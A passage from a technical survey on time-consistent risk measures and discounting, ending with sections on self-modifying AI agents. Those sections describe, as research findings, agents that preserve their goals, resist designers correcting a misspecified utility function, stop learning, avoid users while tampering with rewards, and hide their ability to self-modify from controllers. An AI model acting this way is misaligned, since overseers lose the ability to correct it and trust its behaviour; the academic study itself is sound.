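Here μ can be the average or a more cautious rule, as long as raising one of the possible values never lowers the result. If raising a value sometimes leaves the result unchanged, as with CVaR, the agent may have several optimal plans and later regret the one it chose.

### Measuring risk one step at a time

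The usual recursive treatment of risk comes from Andrzej Ruszczyński, who works in optimisation. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, set it out for a sequence of costs Z₀, Z₁, Z₂ and so on:

risk = Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + …)).

Each ρ is a coherent risk measure that covers only the next step. It could be CVaR, or the average plus a penalty for worse-than-average results. To make planning practical, Chow and Pavone also require each ρ to depend on the past only through the current state. Coache and Jaimungal use the same construction for their trading and robot programs, but allow measures in which doubling the stakes more than doubles the risk.

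There is little choice about this form. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, give a short argument that a consistent risk measure must work in stages, if it values a known amount at that amount:

1. Let X be an uncertain final amount, and let Y be the value that the agent will give X at the next step.
2. At the next step Y is a known amount, so the agent will value Y and X equally, whatever has happened.
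3. A consistent agent must therefore value them equally today.
4. So today's value of X is today's value of Y, which the agent can find by looking one step ahead.

In the coin example, the agent chooses after tails between a sure 4 and a gamble on 10 or 2. An agent that applies CVaR to the worst 75 per cent at each step values gambling at 1.56 and the sure 4 at 1.33, so it plans to gamble and does so after tails. If the designer chose CVaR to protect the average of the worst 75 per cent of total outcomes, this consistent plan is the worse one, because it halves that average from 1.33 with the sure 4 to 0.67.

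The agent also cares how it learns the result. It would value the gamble at 0.67 if it heard only the final payment, but at 1.56 if it heard the coin's result first. It would therefore pay up to 0.89 to hear the coin's result before the payment, even if it had no choice left to make.

More steps can make the difference larger. Suppose an agent receives 1 for each head in ten tosses of a fair coin and values a gamble by the average of its worst half of outcomes. Applying this measure to the total gives 3.77. Applying it toss by toss gives 0, because tails is the worst half of every toss, even though the chance of getting no heads in ten tosses is less than one in a thousand.

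Chow and Pavone use a recursive measure as a limit rather than as the objective. Their agent minimises its average cost while keeping its risk below a threshold, and it tracks its remaining risk allowance as part of its state. At each step it chooses an action and assigns a new allowance to each possible next state, so that the new allowances together stay within the current one. The agent that must keep its average chance of failure at 5 per cent would pass on an allowance of 10 per cent for tails and none for heads. Its later self then uses the allowance passed on to it instead of applying the original 5 per cent again.

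### Separating caution from patience

Economists arrived at recursive objectives by another route. In the standard objective, one curve u describes both how much a person dislikes risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus studied recursive objectives that separate the two. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed the best-known version in 1989:

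Vₜ = [(1 − β)cₜ^ρ + βmₜ^ρ]^(1/ρ), where mₜ = (E[Vₜ₊₁^α])^(1/α).

Here cₜ is consumption, β is a discount factor, and mₜ is the sure value that the agent considers as good as its uncertain future. A lower α makes the agent more averse to risk, while a lower ρ makes it more averse to consumption that varies over time. If α and ρ are equal, the agent ranks plans by an ordinary discounted sum of utilities that are powers of consumption, with the same exponent determining its attitudes to risk and to variation over time.

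Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person consumes 10 or 2 a day, and the coin is tossed either once for life or again every morning. A person with the standard objective is indifferent between the two, because each day offers the same even chance of 10 or 2. But an Epstein–Zin agent with β = 0.9, ρ = 1 and α = −1 values the single toss at 3.33 and the daily tosses at 5.72, because consuming 2 a day for life is a much bigger risk than consuming 2 for one day.

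This agent keeps to its plans, but it is also willing to give something up for early news that it can't use. With the Epstein–Zin formula, this happens whenever α is below ρ. Some people also want to know their fate early, so this need not be a fault. If α is above ρ, the agent would rather find out late. A designer who chooses α and ρ to set the agent's caution and patience can't separately set how much it will give up for early information.

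### Sets of probabilities that an agent can recombine

An agent that judges each plan by the worst case over a set of probability distributions can also plan recursively if the set is rectangular, a term from Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003). A set is rectangular if combining the first-step probabilities from one member with the probabilities for each later step from any other members always produces a distribution in the set.

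The set in the two-move example is not rectangular. The chance of moving up was either 0.4 or 0.6, but the same for both moves, and the agent paid 100 if the moves differed. Iancu and colleagues enlarge the set by letting the chance be 0.4 or 0.6 separately at the start, after an up move and after a down move, which gives eight combinations. The worst expected cost is then 60 both at the start and after either first move. If the agent can pay 50 after the first move instead of risking the 100, it plans at the start to pay and still chooses to pay after the move.

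The agent removes the conflict by preparing for combinations it had ruled out, but it now pays 50 to avoid a risk that costs 48 on average under both of the probabilities it started with.

Recombination can even override what the agent knows. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3. Suppose the agent will first learn whether the drawn ball is yellow. The urn could have no yellow balls or no black ones, but not both. A rectangular set must still include the combination in which both colours are missing, so the bet's worst-case chance of winning falls to 0. The agent ignores its knowledge that 60 of the balls aren't red only because it will learn the colour in two stages.

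### How far the recursive figure can be from the original

Managers often know which risk measure they want to apply to the total, and need a consistent substitute. Iancu and colleagues prove that enlarging the set until it is rectangular gives the closest coherent substitute that never understates the original risk. For CVaR, this substitute is again CVaR at every step, but with a fraction that depends on the history. If the original measure looks at the worst fraction ε, then after a history with probability P the agent looks at the worst

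(P − 1 + ε)/P

of what can still happen, or only at the very worst outcome if this number is zero or less.

In the coin example, ε is 0.75 and tails has a probability of 0.5, so after tails the agent considers only the worst half of the distribution and takes the sure 4. The substitute becomes extreme at the stricter levels common in finance. If ε is 5 per cent, then after any history with a probability of 95 per cent or less, the agent considers only the worst possible outcome.

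The table compares the two substitutes with the original measure, for the coin example and for the version in which heads pays 20.

| Measure | Heads pays 0: sure 4 | Heads pays 0: gamble | Heads pays 20: sure 4 | Heads pays 20: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the total, before the toss | 1.33 | 0.67 | 9.33 | 10.67 |
| Worst 75% at each step | 1.33 | 1.56 | 9.33 | 9.78 |
| Closest substitute that never understates risk | 1.33 | 0.67 | 9.33 | 8.00 |

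The original measure ranks the sure 4 higher when heads pays 0 and the gamble higher when heads pays 20. A recursive agent's choice on tails depends only on what can still happen, so it must choose the same option in both cases. Every recursive objective therefore departs from the original measure in at least one of them. Applying the worst 75 per cent at each step does so when heads pays 0, and the safer substitute does so when heads pays 20.

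Iancu and colleagues also calculate how large the gap can become for costs that are never negative. Let the original measure average the worst fraction ε of total costs, and let the recursive one use the fractions ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_T at T successive steps. The recursive figure is then at most

max{1, ε/(ε₁ × ε₂ × … × ε_T)}

times the original. With 5 per cent throughout, the limit is 20 times the original for two steps and 400 times for three.

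Choosing other fractions makes the gap smaller. Suppose there are two steps with ten equally likely results each, and the original measure uses the worst 5 per cent of totals. The best recursive CVaR that never overstates the risk uses the worst 22.4 per cent (the square root of 0.05) at each step, and the original figure is at most 2.24 times its figure. The best one that never understates the risk uses only the worst of the ten results at each step, and its figure can be five times the original. Iancu and colleagues find that the understating substitute is always the closer of the two in two-step problems, although it is harder to calculate with more steps. A designer who wants a safety margin therefore has to accept the larger error.

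For other risk measures, even checking the size of the gap is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. But for a broad class of measures that includes CVaR, using the original measure at one step of a two-step problem and the average at the other never overstates the risk. Using the original measure first and the worst case second never understates it, but the reverse order can overstate or understate it.

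### The entropic family

It would be better to have a cautious measure that gives the same figure whether one applies it to the total or in stages. The entropic measure does this. For a total reward X, its value is

F(X) = −(1/θ) × ln E[e^(−θX)],

where a higher θ means more caution. As θ approaches 0, F(X) approaches the average, and as θ grows without limit, it approaches the worst possible outcome.

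With θ = 0.4, the gamble after tails is worth 3.63, so the agent takes the sure 4. Before the toss, the plan to gamble is worth 1.21 and the plan to take the sure 4 is worth 1.27, so the agent already prefers the sure 4. With θ = 0.2, the agent prefers to gamble at both times.

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that no other risk measure will do, if the following conditions hold:

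- Today's value depends only on the probability distribution of the final outcome. They call this law invariance.
- The agent's evaluations are consistent over time.
- A prospect that might lose something and can't gain anything is worth less than nothing.
- Better outcomes never lower the value, and a sure extra amount raises it by exactly that amount.
- There is enough randomness at each step to produce a wide range of distributions.

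The original proof supposed an endless series of steps, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that two are enough.

One can see where the exponential comes from without the full proof. Suppose an agent uses the same rule at each date and will value A and B equally tomorrow. Consistency requires it to be indifferent today between "A with probability p, otherwise C" and "B with probability p, otherwise C". Under law invariance, only those probabilities matter, so this is the independence axiom for equally good options. It leads to expected utility, in the form

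value of X = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

for some increasing function u. Kupper and Schachermayer obtain this wider family, under slightly different technical conditions, when they drop the rule about sure extra amounts. That rule narrows the choice further. If adding a sure amount m to every prospect never changes their order, then u(x + m) must be a positive multiple of u(x) plus a constant. Among continuous increasing functions, only linear and exponential ones have this property for every m.

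Entropic agents are consistent, but their caution depends on the size of the stakes. With θ = 0.2, the agent values the gamble on 10 or 2 at 4.55 and prefers it to the sure 4. If every payment doubles, the gamble is worth 7.27 and the agent prefers the sure 8. The measure is not coherent, because a coherent measure would double the gamble's value when the payments double. Uğurlu notes that if every event can be split into less probable ones, the average and the worst case are the only coherent, law-invariant measures that can be applied in stages without changing the result. A designer who wants something between the two has to give up either coherence or law invariance.

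Beiglböck and colleagues think law invariance is too strong a condition when information arrives over time, because it treats an early answer and a late one as the same risk. They replace it with a weaker condition, which requires two prospects to have the same value only if they have the same distribution and reveal their results in the same way. This allows many consistent measures, including CVaR applied at every step. Under some technical conditions, the agent may use any law-invariant measure for each step, as long as it works backwards from the last step. This is a reasonable defence of recursive CVaR for someone who cares when news arrives, but it doesn't help someone who cares only about the final total.

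### What discounting does to an entropic agent

The theorem concerns a single final amount. If rewards arrive at different dates and the agent discounts them, it can no longer be consistent and also keep a constant attitude to risk.

Suppose an agent applies the entropic formula to its discounted total, with θ = 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.9. On day t, it will choose between a sure 4 and a gamble with equal chances of paying 10 or 2. When it evaluates this choice on day 0, it multiplies the payments by 0.9ᵗ, and it is less cautious because the stakes are smaller. It ranks the options as if it were judging the full payments with θ × 0.9ᵗ instead of θ.

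| Day of the choice | Caution applied to the full payments | Value of the gamble | Plan made on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 3.63 | sure 4 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 3.77 | sure 4 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 4.06 | gamble |
| 10 | 0.14 | 4.94 | gamble |

If the agent restarts its discounting every day, it will apply the full 0.4 when the choice arrives and take the sure 4. It will then be abandoning its plan, even though its discounting is exponential and its risk measure is entropic.

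*Dynamic risk measures* (2010) helps to explain the direction of the reversal. It considers an entropic agent whose caution, measured on a fixed scale, changes over time. The agent's evaluations are consistent if its caution is constant. If its caution only rises, a weaker, one-sided property holds: whenever the later self is certain to prefer a gamble to a sure amount, the earlier self prefers it too. On the scale of day-0 values, restarting the discounting makes caution rise by a factor of 1/0.9 a day. The agent may therefore abandon a plan to take a gamble, but not a plan to refuse one.

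The agent can avoid the reversal by always discounting payments back to day 0. It then keeps to its plan, but its caution about payments, measured before discounting, falls by 10 per cent a day. By day 100 it would judge ordinary gambles almost entirely by their average payment, which may not be what a designer who wanted a cautious agent intended.

Another solution keeps θ constant and discounts after applying the entropic formula:

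Vₜ = rₜ + δF(Vₜ₊₁).

Rosas and colleagues include a recursion of this kind in their general framework. The agent is consistent and equally cautious every day, but the value it assigns to a prospect no longer depends only on the distribution of the discounted total. Suppose it will receive either 10 or 2 on day 2, with equal probability. It values this prospect at 3.06 if it learns the amount on day 1, and at 2.94 if it learns the amount on day 2. It will give up about 0.11 to learn the amount a day earlier, even though it can't act on the information.

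### Hammond's argument and Machina's reply

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that consistent choice leads to expected utility even if one doesn't start from a risk measure. He considered decision trees, which show an agent's choices and chance events in the order in which they occur. His argument for the independence axiom runs roughly as follows:

1. In one tree, chance gives the agent C with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, the agent chooses between A and B.
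2. In another tree, the agent chooses first. It can have "A with probability p, otherwise C" or "B with probability p, otherwise C".
3. The same two distributions of outcomes are available in both trees. If only outcomes matter, the agent should choose the same one in each.
4. In the first tree, once C is no longer possible, the agent faces a plain choice between A and B. If only outcomes matter, it should choose as it would if the tree had begun there.
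5. So it should prefer A to B exactly when it prefers the first mixture to the second.

Hammond derived the independence axiom and a complete ranking of options from his assumptions. If continuity is also assumed, the agent must maximise expected utility.

The naive CVaR agent violates step 5. It takes the sure 4 in the tree where it chooses before the toss, but gambles in the tree where it chooses after tails. The recursive CVaR agent violates step 3 in other cases, because the value it assigns to a distribution depends on the order in which chance events occur.

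Machina rejects step 4. If an agent's preferences violate independence, the value of A to that agent depends on what else might have happened. Cutting off the rest of the tree and treating what remains as a new problem assumes that this dependence has disappeared. Machina compares a risk the agent has already borne to something it has already consumed, which can still affect what it wants next. After seeing tails, such an agent still counts the zero it would have received on heads, so it compares 1.33 with 0.67 and takes the sure 4. It doesn't need resolute choice, because its later self agrees with the plan.

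| Agent | Does only the final distribution matter? | Do its later choices ignore outcomes that are no longer possible? | Does it keep to its plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, recalculated after the toss | yes | yes | no |
| Recursive CVaR | no | yes | yes |
| CVaR with Machina's rule | yes | no | yes |
| Expected utility of the total | yes | yes | yes |

Machina's reply shows that consistency alone does not require expected utility. But an agent that follows his rule has to remember past risks that did not materialize and know how far back to count them. If it started counting at the coin toss, it would take the sure 4. If it also counted a much larger gamble that it survived years earlier, it might choose differently. Two agents with the same money and options could therefore choose differently only because they count different past risks. An expected-utility agent needs to remember only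 what it has received, and an entropic agent that doesn't discount doesn't need to remember even that.

### Preferences over sets of options

An agent can also want to bind itself without any conflict between its selves. In a theory Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed in 2001, the agent ranks sets of options, called menus, before choosing from one. Under the standard theory, adding an option never makes a menu worse, since the agent can ignore it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, an extra option can make a menu worse by tempting the agent. Their main new axiom is that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B.

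Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, this gives a menu A the value

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

Here u(x) is how good option x is when it is the only one available, and v(x) is how tempting it is. The agent chooses the option with the highest u(x) + v(x). The cost of self-control is the highest temptation on the menu minus the temptation of the chosen option.

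In the running example, let u(10) = 10 and u(15) = 15, and suppose that only the immediate 10 is tempting.

| Menu on day 10 | Value if v(10) = 3 | Value if v(10) = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Only the 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 12 (waits for the 15) | 10 (takes the 10) |

If the temptation is 3, the agent resists it and gets the 15, but it would still give up to 3 in value to have the 10 removed beforehand. A sophisticated hyperbolic agent would not, because it gives up value to remove an option only if it expects a later self to take that option, or if the option changes what some other self will do.

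Gul and Pesendorfer's agent foresees its day-10 choice correctly and has already counted the effort of resisting. On day 10 it does what it expected to do, and no self has a different ranking of menus. In 2004 they extended the theory to an endless series of choices with a recursive formula:

U(z) = max [u(c) + v(c) + δU(z′)] − max v(c).

Each option on today's menu z gives the agent consumption c now and a menu z′ for tomorrow. Only immediate consumption tempts the agent, and the agent discounts the value of tomorrow's menu exponentially.

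The theory avoids a conflict between selves by letting options the agent doesn't take affect its welfare, much as the remedy for Machina's mother was to count the coin toss as part of the outcome. This assumption also makes the theory hard to test against Strotz's. The Philippine clients who locked away their savings may have expected a later self to spend the money, or they may have expected to resist and wanted to spare themselves the effort. Opening the account fits both explanations, because once the money is out of reach, nobody can see whether the client would have spent it.

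## What would such an agent do if it could rewrite itself?

Gul and Pesendorfer's agent gives something up to remove a tempting option. An agent that could edit its own program could instead change the objective that would make its later self take the option. This is self-modification, an action that changes the agent's own future policy or objective. Most of the theory concerns artificial agents, since people have little power to change their preferences at will.

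### Judging the future by present or future goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models two kinds of self-modification. In policy modification, the agent chooses, as part of each action, the policy it will follow from the next step. In utility modification, it instead chooses the utility function that its next self will maximise. The two kinds overlap almost completely, because every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives full utility when the latest action is the one the policy requires and none otherwise.

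What an agent does with this power depends on how it evaluates the results. Everitt and colleagues compare three types of agent:

| Agent | Utility function it applies to later events | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | present or future | seeks changes that make it easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | its present one | its present one | indifferent |
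| Realistic | its present one | the one it will really have | makes only harmless changes |

In their example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. The hedonistic program makes the replacement because the new function will give every later outcome the maximum score. The ignorant program is indifferent because it assumes that it will go on playing as it does now whatever it changes about itself, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic program keeps its original function because it predicts that its later self would otherwise stop trying to win, and it evaluates that outcome with its current function, which rewards winning.

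Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under its original utility function, at the histories the agent actually reaches. This formalises an argument the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made in 2008. He thought that intelligent systems would tend to preserve their goals because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later selves share it.

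### What the proofs assume about discounting

This result does not cover the hyperbolic agent, because Everitt and colleagues assume throughout that the agent discounts by a single constant factor.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) first allows any weight w(t) on the utility of an event t steps ahead, as long as the weights have a finite sum. One of the agents he describes has a receding horizon and is dynamically inconsistent. But when he turns to self-modification, he replaces these weights with a constant discount factor γ so he can write the value of a policy as a simple recursion.

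He then proves that the agent will never change its policy, provided that the environment cannot read or alter its program and that the agent makes only changes that are strict improvements. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that at some history the agent would do strictly better by switching to another policy than by keeping its present one.
2. Then there is some observation after which the other policy has the higher value.
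3. Each policy's value at that point is the utility of the history so far plus γ times the value of what follows. Subtracting the same utility from both and dividing by γ shows that what follows under the other policy is also worth more.
4. But the agent's present policy already chooses the best available action and successor policy at that point, so this is impossible.

Hibbard concludes that the agent will not alter its utility function or its discounting. Step 3 fails for a hyperbolic agent because there is no single number to divide by. Today the agent gives the next three days weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Tomorrow it will give those same days weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which are 2, 1.5 and 1.33 times today's.

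*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers agents whose objectives change for reasons other than discounting. At each step, these agents optimise their current reward function, so their plans may change if the function does. Under certain assumptions, an agent that takes this into account when planning can have only one goal concerning its reward function, which is to preserve it. In one example, such an agent gathers rocks while avoiding both its user and the parameters of its reward function.

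An exponential agent preserves its objective by leaving its program alone. A hyperbolic agent has to rewrite its program to preserve its present ranking, because an unchanged program would always measure delay from the current day and so produce a different ranking.

### Fixing today's weights to the calendar

Neither Everitt and colleagues nor Hibbard derive what the agent would write. It follows from Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which requires each later set of weights to be a multiple of the first. For an agent that weights rewards by 1/(1 + delay), the derivation is short:

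1. The day-0 self wants its best plan to remain best for every later self, in whatever environment the agent may face.
2. By the theorem, the weight that the day-k self gives to day t must therefore be a multiple of 1/(1 + t).
3. The multiple has no effect on any choice, so the day-0 self can set it to 1.
4. On day k, a reward s days ahead then has a weight of 1/(1 + k + s).

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, propose the same formula for an artificial general intelligence and say they knew of no earlier model of an agent that could make its own preferences consistent at a cost. In a short LessWrong post, *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) had already suggested that a hyperbolic agent able to modify itself perfectly would fix its discount curve to one point in time.

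In the running example, anchoring makes the day-10 self wait for the 15 instead of taking the 10. Under the day-0 weights, this raises the value of the outcome from 0.91 to 1.25, so a sophisticated agent will pay up to 0.34 for the change.

The new objective is consistent but not exponential. The table shows how much larger a reward must be for the agent to accept it one day later instead of immediately.

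| Day of the choice | Never rewritten | Rewritten on day 0 | Rewritten on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 9.1% | 100% |
| 90 | 100% | 1.1% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

The agent that rewrote itself on day 0 grows more patient every day, and by day 100 it hardly discounts a one-day delay. An otherwise identical agent that gained the ability to rewrite itself on day 90 is still fairly impatient on day 100. If both can have 10 on day 100 or 10.5 on day 101, the first waits for the 10.5 and the second takes the 10. The final objective therefore depends on when the agent rewrote itself as well as on its original weights.

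Once a quasi-hyperbolic agent has anchored its weights, only day 0 has a special weight. From day 1 onwards, each day's weight is the same factor δ times the previous day's, so the agent discounts exponentially, as in the standard model.

### An agent that runs out of things to care about

The agent with a two-step horizon gets a reward for stopping that rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. If it anchors its weights at step 1, it cares equally about steps 1 and 2 and not at all about later steps, so it continues once, stops at step 2 and collects 2/3. A sophisticated version would give up as much as 1/6 in reward to make this change if it expected the equilibrium in which it stops at step 1, and nothing if it expected the one in which it stops at step 2.

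From step 3 onwards, the rewritten agent is indifferent to everything. It has no reason to prefer a large reward to none, or to stop anyone from changing its program again. The first self has no objection, because nothing from step 3 onwards matters to it. Lattimore and Hutter's definition excludes the rewritten agent's objective because it requires every self to give positive weight to at least one remaining step.

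For the same reason, the first self doesn't need to go this far. It could write a rule that sets only the choice at step 2 and then restores the moving horizon. Both versions are equally good by the first self's weights, so its objective doesn't determine which one it will write. With the narrower rule, the agent would be inconsistent again from step 3.

### Conflicts that don't come from discounting

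Anchoring discount weights does not help an agent whose conflict comes from something other than discounting, but such an agent can still rewrite itself. The CVaR agent in the coin example can write its threshold of 4 into its program before the toss. This change is worth up to 0.67 to the agent.

The agent that wants to spread its expected visits over two rooms has no threshold or set of weights to fix, but it can use Everitt and colleagues' construction and give itself a utility function that rewards going to room B after tails. Its later self will then go to B because that function rewards it, not because going there evens out the visits. In principle, an agent with unlimited power over its own policy can remove any conflict between its selves by making its current plan its goal.

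### Which agents would pay for the change?

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that there are several ways to formalise an agent that uses hyperbolic discounting, which is not a problem with exponential agents. The value of self-modification depends on which formalisation is used.

| Agent in the running example | Reward it expects on day 0 if it changes nothing | Most it would pay to anchor its weights |
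|---|---|---|
| Naive | 15, wrongly | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 10 | 0.34 |
| Resolute | 15 | 0 |
| Already facing a penalty of 3 for taking the 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Exponential, with a factor of 0.9 | 15 | 0 |

The naive agent would gain as much from anchoring as the sophisticated one, but it doesn't know this. Its mistake resembles that of Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, because both expect to keep following their present plan. But the two mistakes can occur separately. An agent that misjudges its future discounting may still understand what editing its program would do, in which case it would refuse to damage itself but see no point in anchoring.

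The resolute agent already waits for the 15, so the day-0 self gains nothing from the change. If it thought it had a 10 per cent chance of giving in on day 10, anchoring would be worth about 0.03 to it. The change would also spare its day-10 self from acting against its own weights.

The exponential agent has no conflict to remove, although it may have other reasons to change its objective. Omohundro gives examples from bargaining, where an agent vulnerable to blackmail, for example, might benefit from visibly giving itself a dislike of giving in. Miller and Yampolskiy extend the point to a single agent over time, whose later selves are in some sense other agents it has to deal with.

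### Is inconsistency unstable under reflection?

Contributors to LessWrong often argue that dynamic inconsistency must be a fault because an inconsistent agent is unstable under reflection, meaning that it would change its objective if it examined it and could change it. That prediction is right for a sophisticated agent that can make the change easily and expects a conflict to affect what it gets. The change would also last, because once the agent has anchored its weights, its later selves rank plans as the first self did and have no reason to undo it.

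How much the agent gains from rewriting itself depends on its environment. If the later reward in the running example is 30 instead of 15, the agent waits anyway and would give up nothing to rewrite itself. The person who divides 110 units over three days would give up only about half a unit.

An agent free to choose would keep its own discount curve and anchor it rather than become an exponential discounter, because no constant factor reproduces its present preferences in every environment. On day 0, for example, the hyperbolic agent prefers 10.5 on day 101 to 10 on day 100. It will wait for the 10.5 if it anchors its weights, but if it adopts a constant factor of 0.9, it will take the 10, because 10.5 × 0.9 is only 9.45. A factor closer to 1 would fix this choice but would make the agent more patient about the next few days than its day-0 self wants.

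The instability doesn't show that the later self is mistaken either. If the day-10 self could choose, it would give up as much as 2.5 to undo a change made on day 0. Each self would like its own weights to be kept, and the earliest self that can rewrite the program determines which are. Miller and Yampolskiy note that each self can be fully rational in the economist's sense, with complete and transitive preferences that it acts on.

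According to abramdemski, people sometimes resolve the conflict by accepting what their later selves will want, deciding to live in the present instead of holding themselves to long-term plans. Miller and Yampolskiy reply that this is impossible by definition for the agent, because if it found its later choices acceptable, the weights that count against those choices would not be its real objective.

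That argument works only if the discount weights describe everything the agent cares about. Suppose the day-0 self also places a value of 0.5 on leaving the decision to its day-10 self. It would then refuse to anchor its weights even if it could do so without a penalty. But its best plan would be to let the later self decide, so it would no longer be dynamically inconsistent in this case.

Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, raises a different worry, about what happens to goals that discount quickly. He considers a person with a long-term and a short-term source of reward, much like work and play in Pitis's example. Freezing the present objective almost eliminates the short-term source. If the two rewards start with equal weight and have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the long-term reward counts about 357 times as much as the short-term one after ten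 steps.

Giving both rewards the same factor has the opposite fault. If both factors are 0.9, the total weight of the short-term reward over an endless future rises from 2 to 10. Armstrong's third suggestion is to choose a new objective by its results, so that the person keeps roughly the same mix of rewards but gets them more efficiently.

In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy answers that freezing is correct by definition, because an agent designing its successor should give it the agent's current objective. Her answer is right about what the present self would do, but not necessarily about what an outsider should do on the person's behalf. A person who enjoys occasional indulgences may not want to lose them all just because today's calculation gives distant ones little weight.

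### Putting off the change

Self-modification may itself be the kind of task that an impatient agent postpones. Suppose the agent in the running example can anchor its weights on any day for a fee of 0.30, payable at once. The most it would pay if it had only that day to act varies as follows:

| Day | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most it would pay | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0 |

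The day-8 self will pay the 0.30 if no earlier self has, because it is the last self with anything to gain. The day-7 self predicts this and waits, because it counts a fee due tomorrow at half its value. Every earlier self reasons the same way. The sophisticated agent therefore rewrites itself on day 8, or on day 7 if the fee is 0.45. If the fee is above 0.50, the agent never rewrites itself.

The delay is harmless here because the agent gets the 15 if it anchors on any day up to day 8. An agent that faced a new choice every day would act on its old weights during the delay, and would then anchor the weights of a later self.

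Miller and Yampolskiy suggest other reasons for an artificial agent to delay or avoid the change. Its designers may have blocked access to its utility function. The agent may directly dislike being changed, or it may want to keep the people who control it from learning that it can change itself. Making the change could also take time that the agent would rather spend gathering resources.

### Partial control

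An agent may have only limited control over its program. Suppose it can change the constant κ in 1/(1 + κ × delay) but can't make the weights depend on the calendar date. Lowering κ from 1 to 0.4 secures the 15, because the day-10 self will then value it at 15/1.4 = 10.7. But the agent remains inconsistent. Whenever a reward is immediately available, it will demand a 40 per cent premium to wait one day. On day 100 it will still demand this, although its day-0 self would have accepted 1 per cent for the same wait.

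An agent that can't change its objective at all might weaken its later self instead. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an agent that reduces its later self's intelligence or information, so that the later self does better to trust the agent's original plan than its own judgement. This requires the agent to foresee most of the situations its later self will face, and it may make its later self decide badly.

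Anchoring also depends on a reliable measure of elapsed time. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that relativity complicates this for an agent that expects to travel close to the speed of light or near a black hole. If its later self is only partly bound by its earlier preferences, it might choose its route to change how much time its own clock records.

### What anchoring leaves flexible

Unlike a locked savings account, anchored weights let the agent respond to an urgent need. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an unpaid bill will raise the value of the early reward on day 10 from 10 to 20. The agent will know by then whether this has happened.

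| Arrangement made on day 0 | Choice without the bill | Choice with the bill | Value on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | early reward | early reward | 1.09 |
| Early reward removed | the 15 | the 15 | 1.25 |
| Weights anchored | the 15 | early reward | 1.36 |

The anchored agent does better than the locked one because it has fixed only how it weighs the two dates, and its rewards still reflect what it learns. It therefore doesn't have to trade flexibility for commitment when a need is reflected in its rewards.

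Anchoring does not help if the agent's account of what is rewarding is wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If its function is supposed to change as it learns what its designers value, it may even rewrite itself to stop learning. By the same reasoning, a hyperbolic agent that has anchored its weights would resist anyone who tried to restore the original weights.

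### Errors and interruptions

The proofs also assume that the agent evaluates each change perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop this assumption but keep exponential discounting. If the agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to ε in value, then by step t its modifications may have cost it as much as

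min{ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)},

measured from step t onwards, where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is the most the agent could have earned. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.1 by step 23 and 1 by step 45. By step 67 it is 10, which is everything.

The loss grows because discounting makes later losses look small. A loss of 1 after 44 steps has a present value of about 0.01, so an agent with that margin of error may accept a change that causes it. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. Mistaken beliefs and a wrong discount factor have milder effects. An agent that optimises perfectly with the wrong factor loses value, but being able to modify itself doesn't make the loss grow over time.

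The theorem does not apply to hyperbolic agents, but we can compare how much the two kinds of discounting shrink a single loss. Under hyperbolic discounting, a loss of 1 after 44 days has a present value of 1/45, or about 0.022. An agent with the same margin of error would therefore reject a change that caused this loss.

Even a perfect optimiser may be unable to change itself permanently. Suppose each self can set only the weights of the next day's self. The day-0 self gives the day-1 self anchored weights. The day-1 self then ranks plans the same way as the day-0 self, so it does the same for the day-2 self, and so on. The day-0 self's preferences can last indefinitely this way.

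This chain breaks if the program reverts to its original form. With a 1 per cent chance of reverting each day, the day-0 weights have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 days. If the program reverts on day 60, it regains its full impatience and will anchor new weights that count delay from day 60.

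## How well can an observer predict each kind of agent?

To predict an agent that has anchored its weights, an observer has to know those weights and the date the agent anchored them. Predicting other agents requires different information, even if the observer knows the environment completely.

### What the observer has to know

| Agent | What the observer needs to predict its whole course |
|---|---|
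| Naive | its objective at every date |
| Sophisticated | its objective at every date, and which equilibrium its selves play |
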